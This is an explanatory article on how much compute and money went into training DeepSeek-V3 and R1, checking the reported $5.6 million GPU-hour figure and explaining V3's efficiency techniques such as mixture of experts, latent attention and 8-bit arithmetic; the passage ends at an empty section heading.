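# Near-frontier language models trained on modest compute, 2024 to 2025: DeepSeek-V3, R1, small distilled models and what they cost

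## The models, and how training compute is counted

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It began within High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had been buying graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI) for its own trading. High-Flyer spun it off in May 2023, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*. Around the turn of 2025, DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American systems on many standard tests, and it put the cost of the computation behind V3 at under $6 million. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

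### Two releases and a fall in the market

The files of V3 appeared online without documentation on 25 December 2024, and an announcement and technical report followed a day later. DeepSeek (2024) set a price of $1.10 per million output tokens from February (a token is a short word or a fragment of one), compared with $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called the training cost by far the most interesting detail. V3 had taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had taken eleven times as many. People in the field noticed this at once, but Patel and colleagues observed that the wider American public did not care for another month.

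R1 came out on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as on par with that of o1, an OpenAI model first previewed in September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering. R1's licence allowed anyone to sell products built on it or to train other models on its output, and DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and computing, put the price of R1's output at about $2.20 per million tokens, compared with $60 for o1.

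On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US history and more than double the previous record, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Shares in power companies also fell, with Constellation Energy down 20% and its rival Vistra down more than a quarter, according to McKenna (2025), *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. Those falls make sense if investors had concluded that good models would need far fewer chips, and therefore far less electricity, than they had assumed.

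Press reports that day confused two DeepSeek models. McKenna wrote that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. But the $6 million was DeepSeek's figure for V3, and the model that matched o1 was R1, for which DeepSeek had not yet published a cost. Dario Amodei rejected the popular claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that DeepSeek does not "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions". As chief executive of Anthropic, he had an interest in the matter, but he accepted the $6 million figure and objected only to the comparison.

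The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date. In late 2024 it consisted of GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. GPT-4o dated from May 2024, and by the end of January 2025 OpenAI had already shown results for o3, a much stronger model than o1. Willison called V3 frontier-class "at least for the 2024 version of the frontier". He was right to add that qualification, because by December 2026 the frontier is several generations further on. DeepSeek has since replaced both V3 and R1, releasing V4-Pro in August 2026 and an updated V4.1-Flash in October.

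The episode still matters because it raised two questions that can't be answered from a share price: how much compute was enough to get that close to the frontier, and what the published figures leave out. Answering either requires some vocabulary.

### From text to a model that reasons

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes those probabilities with its parameters, the numbers set during training. V3 has 671 billion parameters.

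Pretraining is the first stage and usually by far the largest. The model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and electronic books. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

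That habit comes from post-training, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the second model, describes as usually having two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek calls its model V3-Base before these steps and V3 after them. R1 also starts from V3-Base, so it shares V3's design and nearly all of its training compute.

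Unlike an ordinary chat model, a reasoning model such as o1 or R1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The chain often runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which the model may try an approach, check the result and start again. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour because longer attempts more often end in a correct answer. This also shifts some of the computation from training to use, since the model has to generate these tokens each time somebody asks a question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

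### Operations, GPU-hours and utilisation

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. For a language model a simple rule gives the total to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, which adds four operations per parameter. A finished model generating text needs no backward pass, so it uses only about two. The rule ignores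 the work of relating each token to the earlier text, which is a small share of the total unless the text is very long.

The rule counts only active parameters because models like V3 don't use every parameter on every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It stores 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on any one token, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on the same text would have taken about eighteen times as much arithmetic if every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters.

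Nobody rents chips by the operation, however. Prices attach to GPU-hours, and the step from operations to hours depends on how fast the chip can work at best and on how much of that speed the training run actually gets. The second quantity is utilisation. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so utilisation is always well below 100%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the conversion:

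cost = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a model stores 10 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and trains on 100 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 600,000 seconds, or 167 hours, at full speed. At 25% utilisation the job would take four times as long, 667 GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $1,330. Eight such chips would finish in three and a half days. If better engineering raised utilisation to 50%, the cost would halve but the training compute would stay the same.

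A developer can use fewer GPU-hours either by needing fewer operations or by performing more operations in each hour, and a figure in GPU-hours does not show which of the two happened. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule makes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, eleven times V3's total. It also used eleven times as many GPU-hours. The GPUs therefore performed about the same number of operations per hour in both runs, and V3 used fewer GPU-hours because it required fewer operations.

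Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, the chip DeepSeek used (a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with US export rules). They assume lower values for reinforcement learning, because much of that stage consists of generating text, which keeps the chips less busy. Utilisation is measured against the chip's peak speed, which depends on the numerical precision used. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at about 1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit run can therefore have a lower utilisation than a 16-bit run and still be faster.

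### Four sums that go by the name of cost

In arguments over DeepSeek, people have used "cost" to mean at least four different sums, and the largest is several hundred times the smallest.

The smallest figure is the rental value of the final training run, which is the GPU-hours used multiplied by a market price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million on this basis, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek later gave a figure of the same kind, $294,000, for the further training of R1, as Scientific American reported in September 2025 in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A developer may not actually pay this rent. DeepSeek, for example, mostly runs its own data centres. The method tends to overstate the run's cost for developers who own their chips. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated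 the cost of frontier models' final runs from rental prices and also from hardware depreciation and electricity. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average.

Besides the final training run, a project's total compute includes small-scale experiments, failed attempts, the generation of training data, and models that are never released. DeepSeek's technical report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The amount this adds varies by company, but it can easily be more than the final run itself. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. That share describes a company's whole research programme over a year, so multiplying V3's $5.576 million by ten would not give the cost of the V3 project.

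Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at a further $944 million. These are all outside analysts' estimates. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses them for trading. V3 was trained on 2,048 GPUs, about 4% of the estimated total. The rest are still relevant, because a company needs spare chips to run experiments. But the same servers will also be used to train later models and answer users' questions, so it makes little sense to charge their full price to V3.

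Total company spending is broader still and includes salaries, data and serving customers. Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models they studied closely, among them GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. No comparable breakdown exists for DeepSeek. Amodei argued that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies, but he inferred this from the reported 50,000 chips, a figure he said he could not confirm, and he was arguing for stricter export controls at the time.

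Headlines claiming that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost its American rivals billions compared the smallest of these sums for DeepSeek with one of the largest for its rivals. Comparing the final training run on both sides would be fairer. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If he counted roughly as DeepSeek did, V3's final run was about four to ten times cheaper. That is a large saving, but far smaller than the factor of several hundred that the headlines implied.

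## How the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 was reached

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides V3's GPU-hours among three stages of training and prices them all at $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

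Pretraining makes up about 96% of the total. Context extension, which is further training on longer texts, raised the amount of text V3 can process at once to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have finished post-training in two and a half hours.

DeepSeek excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" from the total. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design and train again to see how much that part contributes. The exclusion probably matters most for the post-training entry. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a 32-billion-parameter open model from the Allen Institute for AI, puts post-training at about 9 of the 56 days the whole model took. Its developers ran each stage several times with different settings and kept the best result. DeepSeek presumably ran similar trials, and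 the 5,000 GPU hours listed for post-training leave little room for them.

DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total pretraining hours rather than measured them directly. It reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster, and multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours. If the total was calculated this way, it may leave out hours lost to breakdowns.

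### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

A rough calculation can test whether 2,048 GPUs could have pretrained V3 in the reported time. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at six per active parameter per token. Spread over 2,048 GPUs, 2,664,000 GPU-hours comes to about 54 days. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, the cluster would perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish in a little over 12 days. The run took 54 days, so its utilisation was about 23%.

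That percentage depends heavily on which peak goes into the sum. Nvidia makes chips of this generation in two forms: a PCIe card, which fits a standard slot, and a faster SXM module, which needs a purpose-built board. Epoch AI assumed the PCIe card. But Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, write as DeepSeek's own engineers that the company uses the SXM version. Patel and colleagues note that the H800 has the same computational power as the H100, and Nvidia lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The same run then has four possible utilisations:

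| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | V3's utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, 8-bit (Epoch AI's assumption) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 23% |
| PCIe, 16-bit | 0.75 × 10¹⁵ | 46% |
| SXM, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |
| SXM, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 35% |

In every row the GPUs work at the same speed, about 343 trillion useful operations per second each. Only the bottom two rows apply to the chips DeepSeek says it used. Neither peak is quite right even then, because V3's training mixed 8-bit arithmetic with higher precision for the more sensitive steps. (Denain and Wu's two peaks for the H800, 1 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁵, seem to take the first from the SXM version and the second from the PCIe version.)

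DeepSeek published its own utilisation in May 2025, in a paper by Zhao and colleagues that compared two ways of wiring the cluster's network. V3 trained at almost the same speed on both. On the network DeepSeek had used for V3, the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, at 38.9% or 43.7% of its 16-bit peak, depending on how the computation is counted.

The two percentages differ in how they count attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the text before it. Some software computes attention as a grid of every token against every other, but about half of the grid is wasted because a token can't use text that comes after it. The 38.9% figure includes only the useful half, and the 43.7% figure includes the whole grid. The rule of six omits attention, which is why it gives 35%. Including the useful half, Zhao and colleagues put the work at about 250 billion operations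 per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. By their count, V3's pretraining took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Chip utilization for this one run can be reported as 17%, 23%, 35%, 39% or 44%. Most of the difference between 23% for V3 and around 40% for an American model comes from the choice of peak speed used in the calculation, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek wasted far more of its chips' time.

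### Time lost to breakdowns

At 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. That is all the pretraining time DeepSeek reported, which leaves no allowance for interruptions. DeepSeek wrote that the run was very stable, with no irrecoverable loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's prediction error) and no return to an earlier saved version. But hardware fails even when training goes well. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone during the training of Llama 3.1 405B, though that run used up to 16,000 GPUs, about eight times as many as V3's.

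*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model trained by a Swiss supercomputing centre, gives GPU-hours both with and without lost time. The main run of the 70-billion-parameter version took around 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers estimate that a realistic run, with overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. If V3 lost time in the same proportion, its run would have cost about $8 million. That is probably too high, because DeepSeek used a smaller cluster that its engineers knew well, but it gives some idea of the size of the error.

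*Olmo 3* cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of the usual way of reporting cost, but its own figure covers all the time between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, including crashes, restarts and repeated post-training runs. The total was about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at the same $2 per GPU-hour. This method is a better basis for planning a similar project, although it too leaves out the earlier research, which the developers did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

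### How plausible the figure is

Outsiders can verify V3's size because DeepSeek released the model, and Epoch AI did so from its configuration file. V3 has 58 layers with 256 selectable experts (sub-networks) each, and each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Multiplying these together gives 653 billion parameters, so the experts account for nearly all of the stated 671 billion. The same file shows that only 8 of the 256 experts in each layer are active for any one token. DeepSeek could hardly have misdescribed the design, because anyone who runs the model has to follow it.

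Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 385 trillion operations per second per GPU for DeepSeek's cluster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's own training software, gives 368 trillion for V3 on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's result came later and on chips with faster links, so it doesn't prove that DeepSeek reached its reported speed in 2024, but it does show that the speed is achievable.

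V3's training speed was also similar to that of other developers' runs, so it needs no special explanation. Dividing total operations by GPU-seconds gives an average of about 343 trillion operations per second per GPU for V3, compared with 342 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, 312 trillion for Apertus and 300 trillion for the main pretraining phase of Olmo 3. The other three models use all their parameters on every token, which makes it easier to keep the GPUs busy, but DeepSeek had the help of 8-bit arithmetic.

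Amodei pointed out in a footnote that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. They also cannot see how many GPUs DeepSeek used, for how long, or whether it started other full-size runs and discarded them.

Only a very large understatement of the token count would change the cost estimate much. Each additional trillion tokens adds 180,000 GPU-hours, or $360,000, so if DeepSeek had used 20 trillion tokens, the total would be about $7.4 million. For V3's pretraining to cost as much as Llama 3.1 405B's at the same hourly price, DeepSeek would have needed about 170 trillion tokens, more than ten times what Meta used. Understating the GPU-hours would be simpler, but if the true number were double, the GPUs would have run at half the speed that other developers get from similar chips, and the total would still be about $11 million.

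Epoch AI concluded that underreporting was implausible and that the numbers were "if anything high" for a model of this design. The amount of arithmetic needed can be calculated from the number of parameters and a normal quantity of training text, and the reported GPU hours were more than enough for it. Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had been so expensive, with a utilisation of only 23%, and attributed this to the communication between GPUs that mixture-of-experts models require. The 8-bit utilisation falls to 17% when calculated from the peak speed of the GPU's SXM version. This slightly strengthens the argument, because a company inventing a low figure could have claimed a faster run.

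The technology newsletter Stratechery reached the same view on the day Nvidia's shares fell, and put the burden of proof on the doubters. It assumed 333 billion operations per token, well above DeepSeek's own figure of 250 billion. Even with that higher count, its numbers imply that the cluster could have finished training in about two weeks at full speed.

Some sceptics thought V3 was too good for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and suspected that the true amount was larger. Epoch AI replied that Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute and scored much worse. It attributed the gap to design improvements that Llama 3 lacked, and perhaps to better data. The design explanation is better supported, since DeepSeek published its design in detail but said much less about its data. The comparison shows that compute alone is a poor guide to a model's quality.

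Another suspicion was that DeepSeek had hidden chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which American export rules kept out of China. Stratechery guessed that Wang was repeating an earlier remark by Dylan Patel about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, which need not be H100s. Either way, the claim has little bearing on the $5.6 million figure, which covers only the hours of use of 2,048 chips.

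Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* pointed out that DeepSeek, as a Chinese company under export controls, would naturally want to advertise how much it could do with less. But it objected mainly to how people used the $5.6 million figure. It called GPU-hours a very useful measure of efficiency, but considered it "deceptive" to price a model by the cost of renting GPUs for its final training run.

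Most of the prominent criticism was that the figure left out other costs. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the claim that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million on its system "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Fortune, 2025). He said DeepSeek seemed to have given only the cost of the final training round, a fraction of the total. Hassabis leads a competitor, but DeepSeek acknowledged the same limitation in its own caveat. None of these critics showed that the reported GPU-hours were false. The figure is a credible estimate of the cost of one successful run, though perhaps somewhat low because it omits downtime.

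### The same sum for Llama and Claude

Meta published GPU-hours too, so its models can go through the same calculation. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's figures, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model and 7.0 million for the 70-billion one. The $2 price was DeepSeek's assumption, so the table also shows what happens at $1.50 and $3:

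| Model | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | $4.2 million | $5.6 million | $8.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | $10.5 million | $14.0 million | $21.0 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | $46.3 million | $61.7 million | $92.5 million |

A different hourly GPU price would change V3's total by a few million dollars either way, but it wouldn't change V3's cost relative to other models, provided that H800 and H100 hours cost the same. On that assumption, even the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B cost two and a half times as much to train as V3.

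The factor of eleven between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B may be slightly too high. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per GPU while training was running, but the average over all 30.84 million GPU-hours is about 342 trillion. The most likely reason is that Meta's total includes interruptions and perhaps some later training, whereas DeepSeek's pretraining figure appears to exclude downtime. Correcting for this would lower the ratio to nine or ten.

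Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to compare because Amodei declined to put an exact number on its "few $10M's" or explain what the sum included, and Anthropic has published no GPU-hours for it. Changing the assumed rental price of V3's GPUs doesn't remove the difference, though. Even if Sonnet cost only $20 million, an H800 would have to rent for more than $7 an hour for V3's run to cost as much.

Timing explains a good part of the cost difference. According to Amodei, Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before January 2025, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. On that guess, repeating Sonnet's training in late 2024 might have cost $7 million if Anthropic had paid $20 million, or $17 million if it had paid $50 million. That is still between slightly more than V3's cost and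 three times as much. Amodei also considered Sonnet much better at real-world coding, so the two costs are not for quite the same level of ability.

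## How DeepSeek-V3 got more from each GPU-hour

V3's pretraining took about an eleventh of the arithmetic that went into Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because of its mixture-of-experts design, and its GPUs ran at about the same speed. That design normally slows GPUs down because they have to send each other a lot of data. DeepSeek made up the lost time with 8-bit arithmetic and a schedule that runs communication and computation at the same time. It also gave V3 a compressed form of attention, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, and trained it to predict two tokens ahead in the hope that it would learn more from the same text.

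### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a language model, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. V3 has 61 layers, and in 58 of them DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 small ones, called experts, though nobody assigns them subjects. One shared expert processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token.

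A token reaches the router as a vector u of 7,168 numbers. Each expert i has a vector eᵢ of the same length, which training adjusts. The router multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer averages their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and adds the average to the shared expert's output and the original vector. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the nine experts used in each of the 58 layers make up 23 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. Most of the remaining 14 billion belong to attention.

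The eighteenfold gap between V3's stored and active parameters overstates the saving, because an ordinary model would not need 671 billion parameters to match V3's quality. It is better to compare models that perform equally well, as DeepSeek did in January 2024 in the paper that introduced its version of the design. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, roughly matched DeepSeek's own ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. Both had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the mixture-of-experts model used about 40% of the arithmetic, a saving of about two and a half times. DeepSeek has published no such test at V3's size, where the saving could be larger or smaller.

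Google researchers described a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, used 2 of 8 experts per token in 2023. DeepSeek used much smaller experts and added the shared expert. Choosing 8 experts from 256 allows about 400 trillion combinations, compared with 28 when choosing 2 from 8, so the model can fit its processing much more closely to the token.

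### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then get too little training, and the other GPUs have to wait for the ones that hold the busiest experts. Developers usually prevent this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven loads that training minimizes along with the prediction error. But a penalty large enough to balance the loads also makes the model worse, because it pulls the parameters away from the values that predict text best.

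Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed giving each expert a bias bᵢ and having the router pick the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every batch, the training program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small fixed step, 0.001 in their main tests, and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.62 and 0.60 and biases of −0.03 and +0.01 compete for the last place. The second wins by 0.61 to 0.59, but the layer still weights its output by the original 0.60.

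Each comparison used two models trained from scratch, one with an ordinary penalty and one with the bias. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Excess load is how far the busiest expert exceeds an equal share of the tokens.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, penalty | Perplexity, bias | Excess load, penalty | Excess load, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
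| 1 billion | 100 billion | 9.56 | 9.50 | 72% | 4% |
| 3 billion | 200 billion | 7.97 | 7.92 | 52% | 4% |

The experts' loads became far more even, while predictions improved by well under 1%. An older method, Expert Choice, balances loads perfectly by letting each expert select its tokens, but the selection depends on tokens that come later in the text. Wang and colleagues calculated that even a small model of this kind could leak enough information to reveal each next token, which would ruin training.

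DeepSeek repeated the comparison on larger models before adopting the bias for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports results for a model of 15.7 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and a model of 228.7 billion parameters trained on 578 billion tokens. On the larger model, the bias raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 40.2 to 46.3. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

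Another experiment in the same report suggests that most of the benefit comes from letting a single text use its experts unevenly, which casts doubt on the usual explanation for these gains. A page of computer code, for example, can rely on a few experts. DeepSeek tried a penalty that required even loads only across a whole batch of texts, rather than within each text as the usual penalty does. At 1 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with the usual penalty and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide penalty. At 3 billion, the bias and the batch-wide penalty tied again. A penalty therefore seems harmless if it allows uneven use within a text. V3 itself still has a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within one text.

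### Latent attention

When a model generates text, each new token draws on all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, attention needs a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. To avoid recomputing keys and values at each step, the software keeps them in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache. With long texts and many users, this cache limits how many requests a GPU can serve at once.

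V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, but V3 stores only 576. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers, called the latent vector, which two other matrices can expand into the keys and values for all heads. During generation, the software can skip this expansion by merging those two matrices into neighbouring steps. The remaining 64 numbers record the token's position, which the compression can't easily handle.

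Latent attention is often credited with a 93.3% reduction in the cache. The figure comes from DeepSeek's 2024 paper on V2, the model before V3, and compares V2 with the company's older DeepSeek 67B. That model already saved memory with grouped-query attention, a common method in which several heads share keys and values. Latent attention alone accounts for a reduction of 82%, from 194,560 numbers stored per token over all layers in DeepSeek 67B to 34,560 in V2. The rest comes from storing V2's numbers at about 6 bits each on average instead of the usual 16. Together, the two changes shrink the cache to 6.7% of its former size, which matches the published figure.

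Almost none of this helps with training, because the model then processes all the tokens of a text at once and keeps no cache. DeepSeek also compresses the queries, the vectors that the model compares with the keys, and this saves some memory in training. When the model is in use, the smaller cache requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the preceding text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

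Latent attention may also have improved the model's quality, which would count as a training gain. DeepSeek tested it for V2 on a model of about 250 billion parameters trained on 420 billion tokens. MMLU rose from 57.5 with full attention to 59.0 with latent attention, which used a cache 4% of the size. It's surprising that a compressed version would do better, and Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust V2's results. DeepSeek didn't directly compare latent attention with the grouped method, which is the comparison most other developers would want. It tested each against full attention in separate experiments. Latent attention is the main V3 technique that DeepSeek most clearly invented itself, although it had already used it in V2.

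### Predicting two tokens ahead

In ordinary pretraining, the model makes one prediction at each position. V3 also predicts the token after next, using a small extra module with one layer. The module takes the main model's internal vector at that position, combines it with the actual next token and predicts the one that follows. Training adds the module's error, weighted at 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that, to the main error. DeepSeek reasoned that the extra task gives the model more to learn from each token and may push it to plan ahead. Based on the size of its parts, the module adds roughly 4% to training computation.

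The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* tests this on models of the same two sizes as before. The smaller again trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger trained on 540 billion:

| Test | 15.7 billion, ordinary | 15.7 billion, two ahead | 228.7 billion, ordinary | 228.7 billion, two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
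| Error in predicting text (bits per byte) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The gain in programming is large, but the models got no better at predicting ordinary text, and the larger one lost a point on MMLU. Some of these differences may be chance. In its load-balancing test, DeepSeek trained two small models of the same size on the same number of tokens, and they scored 27.1 and 29.6 on GSM8K. The ordinary model in this table scored 25.4. If near-identical models can differ by two to four points, a gain of six may be partly chance.

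The module's benefit is clearer when the model generates text. DeepSeek can keep the module after training to guess one token further ahead, and the main model checks that guess while producing its own next token. DeepSeek reports that 85% to 90% of the guesses are right and that V3 then generates text 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek can also delete the module, and the finished model then takes no more compute to run than one trained without it. Researchers at Meta had published a similar training method earlier in 2024, but their model predicted the extra tokens independently of one another, whereas V3's module takes the intervening token into account.

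### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's Hopper chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and 8-bit numbers also take half the memory and half the time to send. But they are less precise and cover a smaller range. DeepSeek's format, a version of FP8, uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. It has only eight steps between one power of two and the next, it can't hold a number larger than 448, and it rounds anything smaller than about 0.001 to zero.

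Software therefore scales numbers to fit the range before converting them. If one scale covers a whole table of numbers, a single outlier can cause nearly all the others to be rounded to zero. For example, if the largest entry is 10,000 and a typical one is 0.01, scaling the largest down to 448 turns the typical entry into about 0.0004, which the format rounds to zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate scale for every 128 numbers in the vectors passing through the model and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an outlier can damage only its own group.

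DeepSeek also found that when a Hopper GPU adds up long lists of 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a trial with 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. V3's training software therefore moves the partial sum to more accurate 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. It also uses higher precision for sensitive parts of training, including attention, the router and the master copy of the parameters.

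To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two pairs of models, with one model in each pair using 8-bit precision and the other 16-bit. The models in one pair had about 16 billion parameters and were trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. Those in the other had about 230 billion parameters and were trained on 0.9 trillion tokens. The difference in prediction error within each pair stayed below 0.25% throughout, which DeepSeek considered within the normal variation between runs. This is good evidence that the method doesn't fail badly, even in large models, but it doesn't rule out a small increase in error. Even an increase that small could still matter, because 0.25% of an error of about 2.26 is 0.006, slightly more than the whole improvement from better load balancing at 1 billion parameters.

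The safe margin was also narrow. When DeepSeek tried 128-by-128 blocks for the error signals that flow backwards during training, a 16-billion-parameter model became unstable after around 300 billion tokens.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims the first validation of FP8 training on an extremely large model. That is fair for published methods, but the American company Inflection AI had announced in November 2023 that it trained Inflection-2 in 8-bit mixed precision with about 10²⁵ operations, three times V3's total. Inflection didn't explain how. DeepSeek described its method in enough detail for others to copy, which was probably the more useful contribution.

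### Hiding the traffic between chips

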